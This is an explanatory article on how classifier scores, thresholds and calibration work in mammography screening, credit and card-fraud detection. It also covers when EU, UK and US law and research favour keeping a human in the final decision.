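# Machine-learning classifiers as aids to human decisions in medicine, credit and fraud detection

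## Classifiers, scores, thresholds and the roles a model can have

A machine-learning classifier is a model that assigns a case to one of a set of classes, such as cancer or no cancer, after training on past cases of known class. Hospitals run classifiers on scans, lenders on loan applications and payment firms on card transactions. The output is usually a number, and a person or a fixed rule must use it to decide what to do, such as call a patient back for tests, refuse a loan or block a payment. A person often makes this decision. Natali, Campagner and Cabitza, in *Answering the Call to Go Beyond Accuracy*, a paper on assessing medical decision-support software, call full automation "more an exception than the rule". What the person can add depends a good deal on the setting, as three cases show.

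### A mammogram, a loan and a card payment

Germany's breast screening programme takes two X-ray images of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference reviews the exam, and if the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 462,000 women at 12 sites where radiologists could choose to read with the help of a classifier. The classifier tags the least suspicious exams "normal", leaves the middling ones untagged and puts the most suspicious in an alert group, where an alert appears only if the radiologist has already judged the exam clear. The radiologists make the decisions, and their median reading time was 16 seconds for an exam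 tagged normal, 30 seconds for an untagged one and 99 seconds for one in the alert group.

A model for loan decisions takes details of the borrower and the loan and estimates the chance of repayment. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) built such a model for *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* and asked lay people recruited online to act as loan officers. Each participant read the details, rated how likely they were to approve the loan on a scale from 1 to 5, then saw the model's estimate and could change their rating. A real loan officer has more at stake and usually more time, since an application can often wait for hours or days.

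A card payment must be approved or declined quickly. Visa's *Risk Essentials* describes a score that the card network supplies to the bank that issued the card, computed from more than 500 attributes of the transaction and up to two years of account history. *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud*, an article in the trade magazine PaymentsJournal, puts the scoring time at about one millisecond per transaction. According to Visa, rules based on the score can then decline the payment during authorisation. The merchant may also use a classifier. *Transaction risk prevention*, part of the manual of the payment processor Stripe, describes a score from 0 to 99 based on hundreds of risk factors. By default, the software blocks high-risk payments and allows elevated-risk ones, which the merchant's staff can check in a review queue.

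### Scores, thresholds and errors

A risk score is the classifier's estimate of the chance that a case belongs to the class of interest, such as a 20% chance of cancer. It helps to know which class that is, because one case can have scores for several. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* lists separate scores for the chance that a payment is fraudulent, ends in a fraud dispute or leads to an early fraud warning. The merchant's dashboard merges several scores into one level by taking the highest, so an analyst who sees "Elevated" cannot tell from that word alone which outcome the model was estimating.

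A threshold is the score above which a case gets a flag, a treatment, a refusal or a human look. In Stripe's default settings a score of 65 or more means elevated risk and 75 or more means high risk. Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a flag on a case that does not belong to the class: a healthy woman recalled, an honest payment blocked. A false negative is a case that belongs to the class and gets no flag. Four quantities describe the result:

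- Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it leaves alone.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. Medical papers call it positive predictive value.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are positive, whatever the model does.

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so the same model can give many combinations of the two. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) tested a mammography tool with four preset thresholds, from the most specific to the most sensitive. Stripe offers merchants much the same choice, with settings from "Maximize protection" to "Maximize revenue". A threshold that worked on old data may fail on new data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness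 and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers installed Google's mammography model at 12 British sites, the mix of cases had shifted enough that the threshold needed resetting.

Sensitivity is hard to measure because somebody has to find the cases that everyone missed. In screening, these surface later as "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between two rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) counted them in a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the model's support and 73.8% under ordinary double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The Google evaluation found much lower sensitivities, 54.1% for the model and 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each exam. It followed women for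 39 months and compared the model with a single reader, and both choices probably lowered the figures, so a sensitivity is hard to interpret without its follow-up period.

Unlike sensitivity, specificity and precision, discrimination does not depend on the threshold. It is how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged, even though a 20% risk then reads as 10%. Natali and colleagues therefore assess discrimination separately from calibration, the agreement between scores and observed frequencies, and from utility, the practical benefit of acting on the output.

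Some displayed scores are only ranks. Transpara, a widely used mammography classifier, scores each exam from 1 to 10, with roughly 10% of exams at each value, according to Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*. A 10 means the exam is in the most suspicious tenth. By their figures, screening finds about 6 cancers per 1,000 women. Since about 100 of every 1,000 exams score 10, at most about 6% of those exams can contain one of these cancers, even if the ranking is perfect. The same software scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100, and a region at 60 or above gives the whole exam a 10, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. A radiologist may see both a 60 and a 10 for the same breast, and should read neither as a percentage.

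### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens 10,000 cases, of which 1% are positive. It flags 90 of the 100 positive cases and wrongly flags 495, or 5%, of the 9,900 negative cases.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Negative | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged cases are positive, about 15%. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before the model runs, the odds that a case is positive are 1 to 99. A flag is 18 times as likely on a positive case as on a negative one (0.90 divided by 0.05), so after a flag the odds are 18 to 99, a probability of 15.4%.

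The model is not particularly poor, though a person who reviews these alarms may think so because more than five in six are false. A flag raises the chance that a case is positive from 1% to 15%, and only about 1 in 1,000 unflagged cases is positive. Precision is low because negative cases far outnumber positive ones. Perfect sensitivity would raise precision only to about 17%, whereas 99% specificity would raise it to about 48%. If the base rate were 10%, two in three of the original model's alarms would be real. Plain accuracy does not reflect any of this. The model is right in 95% of cases, and a program that never flagged anything would be right in 99%.

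Real screening looks much like the example. Eisemann and colleagues report that screening across the German sites found cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women and recalled 41.9. About 15% of the recalled women therefore had cancer, even though two radiologists and a conference had already dismissed the weaker suspicions. Precision also falls when somebody has already picked out the easy positives. De Vries and colleagues sent 1,345 exams for extra review because the model had flagged them and routine reading had not recalled the women. This review found 11 cancers, fewer than one per hundred flagged exams.

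### Risk scores and confidence scores

A confidence score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that its predicted label is right. It is easily confused with a risk score, because both are probabilities and can come from the same model. If a model predicts "cancer" when the risk r is above 50% and "no cancer" otherwise, its confidence is r when the label is "cancer" and 1 − r when the label is "no cancer". A 20% risk of cancer therefore means 80% confidence in "no cancer". As the risk rises from 0% to 50%, the confidence falls from 100% to 50%. Above 50%, the two rise together.

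If the "AI score" column in a radiologist's worklist holds confidence scores, two women can both show 80% when one has an 80% risk of cancer and the other a 20% risk. A radiologist who sorts by that column to read the urgent cases first will get the clearest cancers and the clearest healthy women mixed together at the top, and the doubtful exams at the bottom. The reverse mistake is to read a 20% risk score as a confidence score. Someone who does this will dismiss it as little better than a guess, although 20% is about thirty times the rate of cancer in the German programme.

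Low thresholds make this confusion worse. A screening service has to act on risks well below 50%, so suppose it flags exams with a risk of 3% or more. It would then flag an exam for which the model gives a 5% risk of cancer. Labelling that exam "suspicious, 5% confidence" makes the flag look meaningless, but "suspicious, 95% confidence" would be false. The radiologist can use the risk itself, perhaps shown beside the base rate.

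Whether a high score is good or bad depends on what it measures. Nizri and colleagues note that people often use "confidence score" for any probability shown beside a prediction. In their loan task the number was the chance of repayment, so a high number was a good sign, whereas on a fraud screen it is a bad one. An 80% chance of repayment is the same estimate as a 20% risk of default, and an officer who moves between two systems with opposite conventions can mistake a likely repayer for a likely defaulter, or the reverse.

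### Four roles for a model

The same classifier can have quite different roles. De Vries and colleagues worked out 17 ways to place a single mammography tool in the screening process for one group of 10,889 women in Scotland. The uses of classifiers across medicine, credit and payments fall into four roles.

When a model acts as an adviser, it supplies a score or a suggestion and a person decides every case. The loan experiment and the alert in the German programme both work this way. The alert appeared on 2,233 exams that a radiologist had judged clear. The radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of the women in those cases turned out to have cancer.

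A model used as a second reader produces its own assessment, which counts alongside a person's. *As Confidence Aligns*, a study of how a model's stated confidence affects people's confidence, describes a related arrangement in which the AI is a "peer collaborator" and the outcome depends on how far the AI and the person agree.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) gives stock selection as an example. Mammography is a more literal one. In one of the Scottish simulations, the model replaced the second radiologist whenever the first radiologist decided not to recall the woman and the model's result matched that decision. A second radiologist read all other exams as usual. At one of the preset thresholds, this cut the reading workload by 37% without missing any cancer that routine reading had found. Nobody tested the simulation's assumption that the first radiologist would read just as carefully with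 the model as the only check.

A model used as a router decides some cases and passes the rest to a person, a step called deferral. Eisemann and colleagues also simulated this role by assuming that no radiologist read the 56.7% of exams tagged normal. The detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, and the recall rate was 15% lower. However, the router would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found among some 155,000 exams tagged normal in the AI group. Linköping University Hospital in Sweden uses its model's scores more cautiously, to allocate radiologists' time. Lyth and colleagues report that two radiologists read each exam scoring 8 to 10 and one reads each of the others, so the model never clears an exam alone.

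When a model is the sole decider, the model and its threshold settle the case with no person involved, as when a bank automatically refuses a card payment. People still choose the rules, but the threshold can change automatically. Stripe, for example, offers a control that blocks more payments while an account is under attack and relaxes again afterwards. Full automation may be the exception among kinds of use, as Natali and colleagues hold, but it could be much more common among individual decisions because card networks handle so many payments.

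### What "human in the loop" covers

"Human in the loop" here means a person decides the case before the decision takes effect. This covers the adviser role, the second-reader role as long as a person still reads each case, and cases a router passes to a person in time. It does not cover cases a router settles alone, or a model that is the sole decider.

Papers use the phrase inconsistently. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) uses it for nearly the opposite arrangement, in which the AI decides and an expert supplies input, and calls it "AI-in-the-loop" when the expert is in control. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes the "human on the loop", who can stop or change a decision that the process would otherwise reach by itself. Stripe's reviewers of elevated-risk payments fit that description, because the payments go through by default and a reviewer who spots fraud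 afterwards can refund them.

A third usage of "human-in-the-loop" concerns how people build the model. *A Two-Phase Visualization System for Continuous Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reserves the term for human input that improves the model's performance, and machine-learning engineers often use it for the people who label training data. A radiologist who outlines tumours on old mammograms to train a classifier is labelling data in this way, and makes no decisions about the patients. The same action can sometimes both decide a case and provide data. When a merchant refunds a Stripe payment and marks it as fraudulent, the refund settles the case and the mark goes back to Stripe as data for its models.

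## Why a person often keeps the final decision

Some classifiers already decide alone. They do so on card payments, where nobody would have time to review each case, and on many online loans, which lenders approve without an officer. Since 2018, American clinics have been able to screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the back of the eye, using software whose result no doctor has to check. Staff photograph both eyes, and the software returns either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to test again in 12 months. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the software on 900 patients and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91% (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, 2018).

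None of the usual reasons for leaving the final decision to a person holds in every setting. People argue that the person knows things the model does not, that errors have serious consequences, that cases change after the model is trained, that someone must answer for the outcome, and that the law requires a person to decide.

### Information the model does not have

*Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the psychologist Paul Meehl, gives the classic example of a person knowing a relevant fact that a formula leaves out. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, however good its record. A loan officer who has heard that the applicant's employer is about to close is in the same position, as is a fraud analyst who has just spoken to the cardholder.

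*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for this kind of knowledge. The test pairs patients whose recorded data are the same or nearly the same, then swaps the doctor's decisions about them. If the doctor relied only on the recorded data, the swapped decisions should fit the patients' outcomes equally well on average. If they fit less well, the doctor must have used other information. The test showed that emergency doctors deciding whether to admit or discharge patients with bleeding in the gut used information that a standard risk score lacked, although the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. A model can therefore be more accurate than a person overall and still lack information that the person could supply.

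The argument for leaving the final decision to a person fails when the person has nothing to add. During a card authorisation, an analyst would have only the same record of hundreds of attributes that the model has. A family doctor usually has no training in grading retinal photographs, so requiring the doctor to confirm the eye-screening result would add little.

It also fails when people use their extra information badly. Meehl worried that experts would see "broken legs", or reasons to override the formula, in too many cases. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which loans that an algorithm underwrote were more profitable and defaulted less often than loans that people underwrote. The human underwriters may well have known things that the algorithm did not, but on balance their discretion reduced profits.

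### Costly and unequal errors

High stakes, perhaps the reason people give most readily, are a weaker reason than they seem for leaving the final decision to a person. If a missed cancer is much worse than a needless recall, the hospital can lower the classifier's threshold for recalling patients without having a person look at each case. A reviewer is worth having only if the review prevents more harm than it causes.

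Suppose the model is wrong with probability p. A reviewer corrects a share q of its wrong decisions but spoils a share r of its right ones. If every error costs L and a review costs c, the review pays for itself when

(pq − (1 − p)r) × L > c

If a model is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer who catches half of its errors and never reverses a correct decision saves an average of 40 cents on a €40 payment, which pays for very little of an analyst's time. On a loan where an error costs €60,000, the same reviewer saves an average of €600. If the reviewer also wrongly reverses 1% of the model's correct decisions, the saving on the loan drops to €12, because 98 of every 100 decisions were correct before the review. A more accurate model therefore needs a more careful reviewer, since more of its decisions can be wrongly reversed and fewer need correcting.

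High stakes are therefore a reason to leave the final decision to a person only if that person is good at telling the model's errors from its successes. That reason is stronger when an error is hard to undo. A customer whose card is wrongly declined can try another card or ring the bank. With the eye-screening software, a specialist examines the patients it refers, but nobody checks the rest. A patient it misses is tested again a year later, if they return. Retinopathy usually develops slowly enough for that delay to be tolerable, but a stroke does not.

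### Cases that change after training

A model learns from past cases, and new ones may differ. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how a sepsis alarm failed at the University of Michigan's hospital in April 2020. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and fever is one of its signs. Covid-19 filled the wards with feverish patients who did not have the bacterial sepsis that the model had learned to recognise, and there were so many false alarms that the hospital switched the model off.

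People noticed the problem and solved it, so the episode supports human control, but it gives less support to having a person on every case. The hospital's committee on clinical AI made the decision, and it could look at alarms across the whole hospital. Somebody who sees only a few cases would struggle to spot a subtler change. If the precision of an alarm falls from 15% to 10%, a doctor who gets 20 alarms a month goes from about three real ones to two, a drop that chance could easily explain.

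American bank regulators treat the problem mainly as one of supervising the model. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped banks' use of models since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

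The main human role in SR 26-2 is "effective challenge", in which objective experts critically examine a model, from its development to its daily use, and get it changed where necessary. They need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to make others act. The guidance also recommends comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes and monitoring it as products, clients and markets change. A lender could do all of this and still let the model decide every loan application without an officer's approval.

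The guidance is not binding, so regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against breaches of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional classifiers but excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that asked a chatbot to assess loan applications would therefore have to develop its own controls. The OCC announced in the same bulletin that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including these two kinds.

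### Someone to answer for the outcome

A person often keeps the final decision because a model cannot be held responsible for it. A doctor can lose a licence, pay damages or explain the decision to a patient's family. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias warned that learning machines could cause harm for which nobody could fairly be blamed, because nobody could predict or control what the machines did. Keeping a person in charge of the decision seems to close that gap.

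The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when a person keeps the final decision, responsibility often falls on the wrong party. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, except that the operator protects the technology and its makers rather than the driver, by taking the blame for failures the operator had little control over. One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude lost control. Blaming only the pilots overlooks the design that gave them so little practice and then returned control to them in an emergency. A radiologist who has to clear a long list of exams with a classifier's help could end up in a similar position.

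Experiments with mock jurors suggest that radiologists may be blamed more for missing a finding if an AI system caught it than if the AI missed it too. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist whom a patient sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions of the story an AI system had also missed the finding, and in others it had flagged it. For the brain bleed, 50% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had missed it and about 73% when the AI had flagged it. For the lung cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%.

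When the AI had caught the brain bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from about 73% to 49% if they also learned how often the AI's flags were false. The fall was much smaller in the lung cancer story. A defence lawyer would have good reason to present the rate of false flags, because a radiologist who dismisses most flags may be reading correctly when most of them are false. The participants read short texts online, without cross-examination or deliberation, and in every story the radiologist had missed a real disease. Even so, a radiologist who expects jurors to judge as these participants did has a reason to recall women who seem healthy to him or her.

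Following a machine's advice can also protect the person making the decision from blame. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose choice of treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar benefit.

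One reply to Elish is that the law can place blame on someone other than the nearest human. Under the American Medical Association's 2019 policy on AI, developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability for the systems' failures and carry insurance for it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people harmed by a defect can claim from the manufacturer. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. This kind of accountability requires an identifiable company with money, which can be held liable even if no individual made the decision. It helps less when a patient wants somebody to explain the decision. It also may not cover missed cases, because a model can miss 13% of them, as the eye-screening software did, without having a defect that a court would recognise.

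### How EU law restricts automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, reads this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains.

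Article 22 has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. It can therefore wait to involve a human until a refused applicant asks for one. The exceptions are narrower for health data. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that Article 22 covers, but it is arguable whether a single declined card payment affects anyone significantly enough to be covered.

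An obvious way for companies to get round such a rule is to separate the score from the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate whether a person will repay. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method, withheld the details as a trade secret and pointed out that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) gives her score as 85.96%, which does not sound bad to a layperson.

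The CJEU rejected this split between scoring and deciding in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It relied on the referring German court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". Where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing it is an automated decision, and Article 22 binds the agency. Otherwise, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could give none because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The CJEU left it to the German court to determine whether German law authorised the scoring.

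Under the ruling, a score's legal status depends partly on how people use it. As Verfassungsblog points out, the same score could count as a decision when one bank refuses everybody below a cut-off, but not when another bank weighs it among other factors. The agency may not know in advance whether its score will count as a decision, though some of its duties apply before it processes the data. It also seems that a lender can't defend itself by employing a loan officer who nearly always goes along with a low score. Records of officers lending to low scorers for good reasons would be much better evidence that the officers make the decisions.

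A second judgment, C-203/22 of February 2025, dealt with what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The information that the firm later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The CJEU held that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a full account of every computational step meets this requirement, but it may be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The court reasoned that people need to know why they were refused in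 order to contest the decision effectively.

Article 22 could still change. The European Commission has proposed amendments that, according to the digital-rights group EDRi (2026), would turn the prohibition into a permission with conditions. A company could then treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop this change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026, and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists no change to Article 22 among the GDPR changes. Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot start until its members settle their own position (The Brussels Times,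 *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), so the original article still applies in late 2026. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

### The UK's reform and the EU's AI Act

Britain has loosened the rule it inherited. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with new Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Companies may now make most significant decisions automatically, as long as they inform the people affected and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, so a British lender has more freedom to automate than a British hospital.

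Under the Act, a decision counts as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling, such as a credit score, produced the decision. An employee who clicks "confirm" on every recommendation would presumably not count as meaningfully involved. The Act sets no minimum for the time spent on a case or the rate of overrides, so the boundary will depend on guidance and the courts.

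The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead regulates the design of the system. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each case, so a system that decides alone could comply if its overseers can monitor it and step in.

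The Act classes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud from that category, so Article 14 does not require human oversight of a model that blocks card payments. A medical classifier is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that device before sale. Most diagnostic software meets these conditions.

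None of these duties has taken effect yet. According to the Society for Computers & Law, a law amending the AI Act was adopted on 29 June 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

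### Software that a doctor can check

American medical law gives software makers an incentive to leave room for a doctor's judgement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software must meet all four criteria:

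1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
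4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on it.

Under the first criterion, a classifier that reads mammograms is a device no matter how thoroughly the radiologist checks it, but a program that works from the radiologist's written findings may not be one. Whether software meets the fourth criterion depends on the information and time that the doctor has. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, describe the patients in their data, and alert the doctor to missing or unexpected inputs.

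The guidance treats two similar programs differently because of how much time a doctor has to respond. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack, from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. A program with the same functions that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains under full oversight. A doctor considering long-term risk can look up the evidence and discuss it with the patient, but a doctor warned of an event within 24 hours may have to act at once. The agency holds that software for critical, urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its basis and because automation bias increases under time pressure.

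The guidance does not bind the FDA or anyone else. Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but it counts as a device, and for many devices the maker must satisfy the FDA first. The eye-screening system went through that process and now works without a doctor's confirmation. American law therefore does not require a human decision here, but it does require more evidence about the software when a human cannot check it.

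### Whether people can do the overseeing

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts that most rules of this kind can work. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) compares what 41 policies expected of people with what experiments had found. The policies assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong and will overrule it mainly in those cases. The research he reviews suggests that people defer to bad advice and reject good advice, and that a rule telling them to use their judgement does not make them reliable.

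Green also argues that if overseers cannot catch errors, rules requiring oversight make a faulty algorithm look safe and let an agency adopt it when the agency could not have defended the algorithm on its own merits. When something goes wrong, there is a person to blame, much as Elish describes. On this view, Article 14's requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard, because people who know about a bias may still be unable to resist it.

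Some evidence, however, suggests that people can catch a system's errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records. Many participants in laboratory experiments have neither experience nor information independent of the score, but these staff had both, which is roughly what the argument from extra knowledge requires.

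Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to do the job, and the right intentions. A tired analyst with hundreds of alerts may lack the self-control, and a loan officer whose manager questions every override may lack the power. An employer can fix some of these problems. Green would probably accept the list but ask for proof that a given workplace meets its conditions.

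That is close to his own proposal. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, show by experiment that its form of human oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before it starts using the algorithm. The burden of proof would move from the person using the algorithm to the institution that adopted it. He wrote about governments, and a bank doesn't put its credit model to a democratic vote, but it could run the experiment. The FDA already makes a modest version of this demand by warning developers that they may need usability tests to find out whether doctors can review the basis of a recommendation.

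## Turning a score into a probability and a probability into a decision

Anyone who must check or overrule a classifier needs to know what its score means. A score of 20% works as a probability only if about one in five cases with that score turn out positive. Many classifiers don't meet this condition straight after training, but simple corrections often help if there are enough cases with known outcomes. Once the score is a probability, the relative harm of false positives and false negatives determines the threshold for acting.

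### Measuring calibration

Write f(X) for the risk score that a model gives a case with features X, and Y = 1 if the case is positive. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p that the score takes,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) defines calibration this way. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to confidence scores, so a label predicted with confidence p should be right with probability p.

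A model's confidence can be calibrated even when its risk scores are not. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of a disease and another 100 an 80% risk, and that 10 patients in the first group and 70 in the second have the disease. The model's confidence in the more likely label is 80% for every patient, and that label is right for 90 + 70 = 160 of the 200 patients, or 80%. But every risk score is ten percentage points too high. A hospital that plans to act on risks should therefore ask a vendor which of the two scores is calibrated.

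Exact scores rarely repeat, so analysts group similar scores into bins. The table shows invented figures for 1,000 loans from a high-risk lender. Each loan's score is its estimated chance of default.

| Score range | Loans | Average score | Defaults | Share that defaulted | Gap | Gap × share of loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 500 | 8% | 60 | 12% | 4 points | 2.0 |
| 20–40% | 200 | 30% | 66 | 33% | 3 points | 0.6 |
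| 40–60% | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50% | 0 points | 0.0 |
| 60–80% | 100 | 70% | 62 | 62% | 8 points | 0.8 |
| 80–100% | 100 | 92% | 76 | 76% | 16 points | 1.6 |

A reliability diagram plots the share that defaulted against the average score. Here each "o" is a bin and the dots mark perfect calibration.

```
Share that defaulted
100% |                                        .
     |                                      .
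 90% |                                    .
     |                                  .
 80% |                                .
     |                              .      o
 70% |                            .
     |                          .
 60% |                        .   o
     |                      .
 50% |                    o
     |                  .
 40% |                .
     |            o .
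 30% |            .
     |          .
 20% |        .
     |      .
 10% |   o.
     |  .
  0% |.
     +-----------------------------------------
      0%      20%     40%     60%     80%     100%
                     Average score
```

Borrowers in bins above the dotted line defaulted more often than the model estimated, and those in bins below it defaulted less often. This model is overconfident because its low estimates are too low and its high estimates are too high.

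Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share positive − average score|

The last column of the table adds up to an ECE of 5.0 percentage points. The largest gap, which Guo and colleagues call the maximum calibration error, is 16 points.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Putting all 1,000 loans into one bin would give an average score of 31.2% and a default rate of 31.4%, so ECE would be only 0.2 points even though the scores were unchanged. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), needs no bins. A forecaster minimizes its expected value by reporting the true probability. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score to ECE for this reason.

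### Calibrated but useless

A model that assigns every case the base rate as its probability is perfectly calibrated. In the German screening programme, where 6.2 women in 1,000 had cancer, it would give everyone a risk of 0.62%, and 0.62% of them would have cancer. Its ECE would be zero, but its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance, and any threshold would recall either every woman or none.

The Brier score can also make a model that always reports the base rate look good. If the base rate is π, the model's expected Brier score is π(1 − π), which is about 0.006 for the screening programme and 0.1875 for random guesses at four-choice questions with a stated confidence of 25%. The screening figure is lower only because cancer is rare, so a Brier score needs to be compared with the base-rate model's score on the same cases.

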